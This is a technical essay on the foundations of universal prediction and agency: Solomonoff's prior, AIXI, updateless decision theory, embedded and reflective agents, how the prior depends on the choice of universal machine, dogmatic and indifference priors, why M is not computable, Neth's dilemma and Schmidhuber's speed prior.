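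Another objection is that human preferences aren't limited to computable worlds. People who care about others would presumably still care about them if the universe turned out not to be computable, but a prior over programs alone gives that universe no weight, so nothing that happens there could influence a decision. M would still predict about as well as any computable method in such a universe, but this helps UDT little because UDT doesn't choose actions by predicting observations. An updateless agent relies most on its weights for worlds it has ruled out and galaxies it will never see, and the error bound doesn't cover those cases.

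### An agent inside the world it models

UDT assumes that an agent can recognise its own decision procedure inside a world program and work out how the program would run under each policy. Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition" does this by supplying probabilities, but doesn't specify how it works. The agent usually can't just run the world program, because the agent is smaller than the world that contains it. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of these problems, such an agent has to rely on models that fit inside the world they describe.

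Soares calls the corresponding problem of prediction naturalised induction. He asks what should replace Solomonoff's set of machines, his measure of predictive success and his preference for short programs when the world computes the agent:

- The environments should presumably be worlds that contain the agent, since almost no machines do. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a machine to contain an algorithm, and it isn't clear that a list of machines includes the real world at all.
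- It's unclear how to score an agent that can build new sensors, or change the world to make it easier to predict.
- The distribution should favour simple worlds, but simplicity may be hard to define for whatever set of possible realities replaces the machines.

Limiting Solomonoff's method to a manageable size makes the first difficulty worse. Suppose an agent considers only programs that are below a certain length and take at most a million steps per turn. To run them all, the agent itself must take more than a million steps per turn. A program for any world that contains the agent must also exceed that limit, so the agent has ruled out every world in which it exists.

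Soares also describes a game that no combination of a separate agent and environment can represent. A box holds ten prizes. The agent can take one of them or try to get all ten by doing a very long calculation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Whether the long calculation succeeds depends on how much heat the agent's hardware gives off while it thinks, but AIXI's environments respond only to the agent's actions. Soares sets out what a solution to naturalised induction would have to cover, but he proves no theorem about it.

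Some later work defines the agent's place in the world more directly. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the environment as a universal computer whose state changes carry out each step of the agent's algorithm. It measures the complexity of the agent's behaviour with that environment as the universal machine.

### Agents that can model each other

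AIXI can't model a world that contains another AIXI, because its hypotheses are programs and no program can do what AIXI does. *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) addresses this by widening the hypotheses to include machines that can consult a reflective oracle. Some of these machines are reasoners as powerful as the agent itself.

The oracle answers whether a given machine's probability of printing a 1 is greater than some number p, even if that machine also consults the oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether its own probability of printing a 1 is greater than 1/2, then prints a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if the answer is no. The oracle would be wrong if it always gave the same answer. But if it answers yes half the time, the machine prints a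 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly 1/2 and the random answer is allowed.

With such an oracle, the agent is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so it can be part of one of them. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* calls this an excellent and perhaps underrated approach, partly because a program can approximate one such oracle with successive guesses. The approach is seriously limited, however, because the agent still has unlimited computing power. It can reason about agents as powerful as itself, but the method doesn't help Soares's agent, which has to reason about a world too big for it to compute.

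In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues replace AIXI's environments with what they call universes, which also give the probability of each action the agent might take. The agent has a prior over universes and predicts its own behaviour along with everything else. Its actions are then evidence about the world, including about other agents that resemble it.

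A prior that favours short programs makes such resemblances more likely. Suppose that every policy takes 100 bits to describe, and that an instruction to copy the agent's policy to another player takes 5 bits. Each different policy has a weight of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but there are about 2¹⁰⁰ of them, so together they outweigh the copy, which has a weight of 2⁻⁵, by 32 to 1. If a player with a different policy matches the agent's moves half the time, each matching move doubles the odds that the other player is a copy. After ten matches in a row, the odds are 32 to 1 that it is a copy.

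This can change how the agent acts in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. If players with different policies cooperate half the time, the agent should defect at the start, when it thinks there is a 3 per cent chance that the other player is a copy. After the ten matches, its expected score is about 3.0 if it cooperates and 1.1 if it defects. In standard game theory, a player should defect even against an exact copy, because the theory treats the two choices as independent.

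Meulemans and colleagues prove that if an agent's prior gives the true universe a positive weight, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities, including those of its own actions. But it is hard to ensure that the prior includes the true universe. If two agents each consider a list of policies the other might have, the best policy for one may not be on the other's list. Adding it changes the other agent's best policy, which may then be missing from the first agent's list, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a predictor exists that avoids this regress, because it can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. Agents that use it eventually settle into behaviour that is almost optimal given each agent's own beliefs, though those beliefs may be wrong about what would happen if the agent acted differently.

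These agents still update on what they see and choose as evidential decision theory recommends, so they would normally refuse to pay Omega after the coin lands tails. Each of their universes also describes less than a complete world, because it assigns probabilities only to the agent's own actions and percepts. Two worlds that differ only in a galaxy the agent never sees count as the same universe, so an agent that cares about that galaxy would still need a prior over complete worlds.

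## How much depends on the choice of machine, and does it matter that the prior cannot be computed?

The length of a program depends on the universal machine that runs it, and there are infinitely many such machines. An agent that chooses a different machine gets different weights for the same worlds. No program can compute the resulting prior, whichever machine the agent chooses. Defenders of M have a standard answer to each worry, but it is hard to give both answers at once.

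### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be two universal machines, with priors M_U and M_V. Because U is universal, some string of c bits, which we can call a translator, makes U process all later input exactly as V would.

1. If a program p makes V print x, the translator followed by p makes U print x.
2. The combined program is c bits longer than p, so coin tosses produce it with 2⁻ᶜ times the probability of p.
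3. Adding up all the minimal programs for x gives M_U(x) ≥ 2⁻ᶜ M_V(x).
4. V also has a translator for U. If that one is no longer than c bits, M_V(x) ≥ 2⁻ᶜ M_U(x).

The two priors therefore differ by at most a factor of 2ᶜ on any string, however long. By the same reasoning, the lengths of a string's shortest programs on the two machines differ by at most c bits, a result called the invariance theorem. Sterkenburg notes that Solomonoff already indicated this result when he proposed his own version of Kolmogorov complexity.

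The number c is constant in that it doesn't depend on x. But even a 300-bit translator, which is shorter than 38 characters of ordinary text, could change a string's probability by a factor of up to 2³⁰⁰. That is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. The odds between two strings could change by a factor of up to 2⁶⁰⁰, since a change of machine could raise one probability by a factor of 2³⁰⁰ and lower the other by the same factor.

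Whether 300 bits matters depends on how much relevant evidence there is. Over a million bits of data, an extra log loss of 300 bits averages only 0.0003 bits per bit. But suppose the prior favours a false hypothesis by 2³⁰⁰ to 1, and each relevant observation doubles the odds in favour of the true one. It then takes 300 such observations to make the odds even, or 300 years if there is one a year.

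The theorem also requires us to choose the two machines before the string. Otherwise, someone can build a machine to suit the string. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), takes a string s of a million coin tosses, which an ordinary machine would almost certainly give a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). He then defines a second machine that prints s if its program is 0 and, if its program starts with a 1, runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. This second machine is universal, and it gives s a probability of more than 1/2. It needs only one bit to imitate the ordinary machine, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the second, because the translator has to contain s.

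### Bigfoot in the next room

In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi applies this trick to everyday life. On some convoluted machine, a very short program encodes the laws of physics plus Bigfoot being in the next room right now. The friend who gave Bigfoot a 50 per cent chance of being there could be using such a machine. Matolcsi accepts that enough evidence would bring the friend's predictions into line with everyone else's, but he has to decide now whether to open the door, and he could be eaten if Bigfoot is there.

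Suppose that on an ordinary machine, a program for your whole life takes 1,300 bits if the room next door is empty and 1,600 bits if Bigfoot is in it. The odds against Bigfoot are then 2³⁰⁰ to 1. The Bigfoot machine runs the 1,600-bit program when its input is 0, and if the input starts with 1, it runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The empty room now takes 1,301 bits and Bigfoot takes one bit, so the odds are 2¹³⁰⁰ to 1 that Bigfoot is there. If the designer instead made the built-in code 1,301 bits long, the two cases would be equally likely, which gives the friend's 50 per cent.

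The error bound still holds on this machine. If the room is in fact empty, the ordinary machine's total log loss over your whole life is at most 1,300 bits, and the Bigfoot machine's is at most 1,301. But the Bigfoot machine has your life up to this moment built in, so it loses at most one bit before you open the door and may then lose up to 1,300 bits at once. The bound limits the total loss but not when it occurs, so Matolcsi can't use it to decide whether to trust the next prediction.

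### Disagreements that evidence can't remove

Once the door is open, the two machines' predictions soon agree. More generally, if a computable law generates the data, the predictions from any two universal machines converge to that law's probabilities, and so to each other. This happens with probability one under that law, but Sterkenburg notes that for any two of these priors there are strings on which their predictions never converge.

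Convergence concerns only future observations. World A, which has many galaxies, and world B, which has one, can give an observer the same data forever. On the machine in the earlier example, A's program had 100 bits and B's had 120, so the world prior favoured A by about a million to one. A second machine could print B's history when given a certain ten-bit code starting with 0 and, when the input starts with 1, run the rest as the first machine would. On this machine A takes 101 bits and B takes ten, so the world prior favours B by 2⁹¹ to 1. No observation can change the odds on either machine.

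One agent is therefore almost certain that a second galaxy exists, the other is almost certain that it doesn't, and they will disagree for as long as they live. They also act differently, because pressing the button that helps people in the second galaxy is worth about nine units to the first agent and minus one to the second.

The choice of machine is thus a much bigger problem for a prior over worlds than for one over sensory data. Someone who only wants to predict can rely on data to eventually make up for a bad machine. An updateless agent never changes its starting weights, and a change of machine that makes the heads program seven bits longer relative to the tails program is enough to stop it from paying Omega. If the weights measure how much the agent cares about each world, as Dai suggests, then whoever chooses the machine is also choosing the agent's values.

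The problem is worse if "the prior over universes" means Lang's weights for laws, because no constant limits how much changing the machine can alter them. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* gives an argument for this, which Lang credits to Cole Wyeth. The argument compares a universal machine with a modified version that makes small weights far smaller.

Suppose the modified machine accepts the code for a law only if the code appears twice in a row. A law whose only code has 100 bits falls from a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻²⁰⁰, a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. For a law with a 1,000-bit code, the factor is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so no single factor covers all the laws. The M of the modified machine still agrees with the original M up to a constant factor, because one of the doubled codes makes the modified machine behave like the original. But that code counts as one law, a mixture of all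 the others, and it now carries weight that the separate laws used to have. Weights based on Kolmogorov complexity don't have this defect, since the invariance theorem applies to them directly.

### The search for a natural machine

The Bigfoot machine is obviously contrived, and Müller tried to make that judgment mathematically precise. His idea is that an unnatural machine is hard to simulate on other machines. He imagines a random walk among universal machines. At each step, the current machine reads a random bit, and the walk moves to the machine that behaves as the current one would after reading that bit. Bits that would lead to a non-universal machine don't count.

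The walk goes straight from the machine with s built in to the ordinary one, but to return it needs about a million coin tosses to come out exactly right. If the share of time spent at each machine converged, the shares would measure how natural the machines are. Averaging the machines' priors, weighted by those shares, would give a prior that didn't depend on any one machine.

Müller proves that the shares don't settle down. He constructs an endless chain of universal machines in which the i-th leads to the next with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁱ. The walk therefore has a probability of at least 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 29 per cent, of following the whole chain and never returning to its start. He compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

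His second proof gives a deeper reason. Renaming the outputs of all the machines by any computable rule, such as swapping 0s and 1s, doesn't change how the machines imitate one another. Each string would therefore have to be as probable as every string that a renaming can turn it into. There are infinitely many of these, and infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to one.

Müller also considers smaller families of machines. Some infinite families do have stable shares, but renaming the outputs of any such family produces another that works equally well. In general, the two families give different probabilities to the same string.

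Müller illustrates the ambiguity with a box of gas. One physicist might record the positions of the particles first and then their velocities, while another does the reverse. They get different strings for the same state of the gas, and a computable renaming converts one into the other. Reading the three lamps from right to left was a renaming of this kind. Müller argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine will run into this ambiguity. He hasn't proved this for every conceivable attempt, but the only obvious way to choose between two encodings is to judge one simpler, and simplicity is what the theory was supposed to define.

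One could still prefer machines with no removable parts. The Bigfoot machine would remain universal without its built-in program, which seems to be there only to rig the result. This rule is a sensible way to reject the worst machines, but it doesn't single out a best one, because what counts as one part depends on the language used to describe machines.

### Bad priors for AIXI

A bad choice of machine can do more harm to an agent that acts than to one that only predicts, because an agent that acts may never do anything that would reveal the mistake. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that some universal priors make AIXI behave absurdly forever.

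Their "dogmatic prior" can make AIXI follow nearly any policy that a program can carry out. Let π be the policy, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The construction goes as follows:

1. Start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ over environments.
2. Define an environment ν that behaves just like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell.
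3. Form a new mixture with a weight of 1/2 on ν and ε/2 on ξ, where ε is a small number such as 1/100. This is still a universal mixture, because ξ contains every environment.
4. While the agent follows π, both parts give its percepts the same probability. The odds in favour of ν therefore stay at 100 to 1.
5. Deviating is worth less than 1/100 on average, since it leads to hell unless the 1-in-101 chance that ν is false comes up. If following π is worth more than that, AIXI follows π.

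Suppose AIXI earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and follows a policy π that gets only every third bit right. It then averages 1/3, less than the 1/2 it could expect from tossing a coin. Its estimate of the rewards from following π converges to the true value, but it never learns what would happen if it did something else. An AIXI that cares only about its next reward avoids this problem and predicts well, because the threat of losing later rewards doesn't affect its choices.

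In the "indifference prior", the machine scrambles the agent's actions with random bits throughout a finite lifetime. Every action then leads to the same percepts with the same probabilities, so AIXI has no reason to prefer one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", which stops AIXItl (a version of AIXI with limited computing time and program length) from taking any action.

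These results also undermine Shane Legg and Hutter's proposed measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own machine. If the measure uses another machine, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and with some machines the policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory, which depends on the choice of machine.

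Leike and Hutter consider requiring the chosen machine to have short translators to and from some reference machine. Someone would still have to choose the reference machine, and their own figures suggest that the requirement would be too weak anyway. With ε at 1/100, the dogmatic machine needs at most seven bits to imitate the ordinary one. The translator in the other direction mainly has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, so it can be short if the policy is simple. By the invariance theorem, the dogmatic machine's total log loss is at most seven bits higher than the ordinary machine's, but AIXI might still do nothing for the rest of its life if it uses the dogmatic machine.

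Exploration can help an agent with the dogmatic prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if it were the true one. The agent would eventually pick an environment other than ν, deviate from π and find that nothing terrible happened. But if hell were real, the same experiment would be a disaster. Leike and Hutter warn that one exploring agent, which eventually learns to act well on average, has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Exploration also doesn't help with worlds A and B, because nothing the observer can do will reveal whether there is a second galaxy.

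### Why no program can compute M

Putnam showed that for every computable forecaster there is a computable string it never learns to predict. M learns to predict every computable string, so M is not computable.

A program can still approximate M from below, with a running total that never exceeds M(x). But a prediction compares two such totals, so at any stage it may be too high or too low. After a billion steps the totals might be 2⁻⁶⁰ for x followed by a 0 and 2⁻⁷⁰ for x followed by a 1, which favours a 0 by about 1,000 to 1. Then a 40-bit program that has printed nothing so far prints x followed by a 1. The odds are now about a million to one in favour of a 1, and they could reverse again later.

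Sterkenburg proves by contradiction that no method can approximate M's predictions from below. If one existed, a program could use it to search the strings 1, 11, 111 and so on until the estimated probability of another 1 rose above 1/2. This would happen eventually, because M's probability for another 1 approaches 1 as the run of ones grows. The program would then add a 0, search the continuations of the result by ones in the same way, add another 0, and repeat forever. Estimates from below never overshoot, so M would give the wrong bit a probability above 1/2 at every one of these zeros. But the infinite string is computable, since a program generates it, so M should learn to predict it, which contradicts the endless errors.

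The estimated predictions eventually settle, but nobody can tell when, so anyone using them has to stop the estimation at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the whole forecaster is computable, and it will predict some computable string badly. If no program can make that decision, Sterkenburg argues, the ideal isn't really attainable.

### Neth's dilemma

In 2023 the philosopher Sven Neth argued that the usual answers to these two problems conflict. His argument, which Sterkenburg summarises, builds on the results above:

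1. Critics say that M depends on an arbitrary choice of machine. The answer is that the predictions from different machines converge as data accumulate.
2. Critics also say that nobody can compute M. The answer is that we can use a computable approximation.
3. Any computable approximation gives some computable strings a probability of zero, by Putnam's argument.
4. Two approximations can have different blind spots. One of them may learn to predict a string that the other never learns.
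5. So two approximations may disagree forever, and the first answer fails for anyone who relies on the second.

Suppose one forecaster limits every program to 1,000 steps per bit and another allows a million. The data come from a program that needs 10,000 steps per bit and whose output no faster program can distinguish from coin tosses. The second forecaster eventually predicts every bit with near certainty, while the first keeps giving each bit a probability of about 1/2, no matter how much data they both see.

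Two forecasters with the same time limit but different machines can also end up like this. The invariance theorem relies on running a translator, which takes time, so a program that just meets the limit on one machine may exceed it on the other once the translator is added.

A defender of M can reply that the approximations are only tools. An engineer who rounds π to 3.14 doesn't believe that π is 3.14, and an agent could likewise have M as its real prior and use approximations to estimate M's probabilities. But if everything the agent does follows from a computable procedure, it is hard to explain what makes M its prior. Rounding π also has a known limit on the error, which approximations to M lack.

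Another reply is to require everyone's approximation to cover the same laws. Two mixtures over a shared list of laws converge if both give every law on it positive weight and one of those laws generates the data. But everyone then has to agree to leave out some computable laws, which M was supposed to make unnecessary. This position may still be reasonable, because it treats the prior as an assumption about the world that people can state and discuss, as many Bayesians treat any prior.

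Solomonoff accepted that M can't be computed and called it a "gold standard" for methods of prediction. Philosophers defend norms for ideal reasoners in a similar way, as standards to approach even if nobody can meet them. Sterkenburg objects that every computable method counts as an approximation to M on some machine, because one can design a universal machine on which the first programs to be tried all carry out that method. Calling a method an approximation therefore doesn't distinguish it from its rivals.

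His objection is weaker once the machine is fixed, because raising the limits on time and program length then adds programs without removing any, and the approximation approaches one definite M. This ideal gives us a direction for improving the approximation, but we can't use it to choose a machine or to work out how good the predictions are at any given limit.

### The speed prior

Schmidhuber's speed prior, proposed in 2002, takes computing time into account from the start. According to *The New AI*, it is based on the fastest way of describing an object rather than the shortest. Schmidhuber postulates that the total probability of all strings that no method can compute within time t is at most inversely proportional to t. Doubling t therefore halves the upper limit on that total.

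The speed prior of x is the probability that a certain random procedure prints a string beginning with x. The procedure first tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes i tosses, the machine may run for up to 2ⁱ steps. It then runs on random program bits, and each bit it reads halves the time limit. A program of ℓ bits that takes n steps to print x therefore contributes roughly 2^(−2ℓ)/n. Each extra program bit divides the contribution by four, because it halves the chance of generating the right program and also doubles the initial time limit needed, which is half as likely to occur.

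Suppose two programs fit the data. One is 50 bits long and takes 2⁴⁰ steps, and the other is 60 bits long and takes 2¹⁰ steps. M gives the shorter program 1,024 times as much weight as the longer one. Under the speed prior, their weights are about 2⁻¹⁴⁰ and 2⁻¹³⁰, so the longer but faster program gets about 1,024 times as much weight.

A program can compute the speed prior to any desired accuracy, because very slow programs add little to the total. But being computable also prevents the prior from being universal. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that Schmidhuber's version learns to predict any deterministic sequence that a program can compute in polynomial time, that is, time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length. They leave open how well it predicts random sequences. They prove that their own variant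 also predicts sequences from probabilistic laws, but only for laws whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time.

The speed prior is also far too slow to use. Filan and colleagues prove that neither version can be computed in polynomial time, so a speed prior is harder to compute than the sequences it is guaranteed to predict. Their method for the variant takes doubly exponential time in general. A doubly exponential function such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ is already about 10³⁰⁸ when n is 10. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) uses a cut-down version with a fixed program length. A computer can finish calculating this version, but there is no guarantee that the result is close to the full speed prior.

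Another drawback of the speed prior is that it can favour a small world over a vast one with a shorter program. Suppose world A has a vast number of galaxies and world B has one, and computing A takes 2⁵⁰ times as many steps. A's program is 20 bits shorter, which raises its weight under the speed prior by a factor of 2⁴⁰, but the extra time lowers it by a factor of 2⁵⁰. The speed prior therefore favours B by about 1,000 to 1, and no observation will correct that preference if it is wrong.
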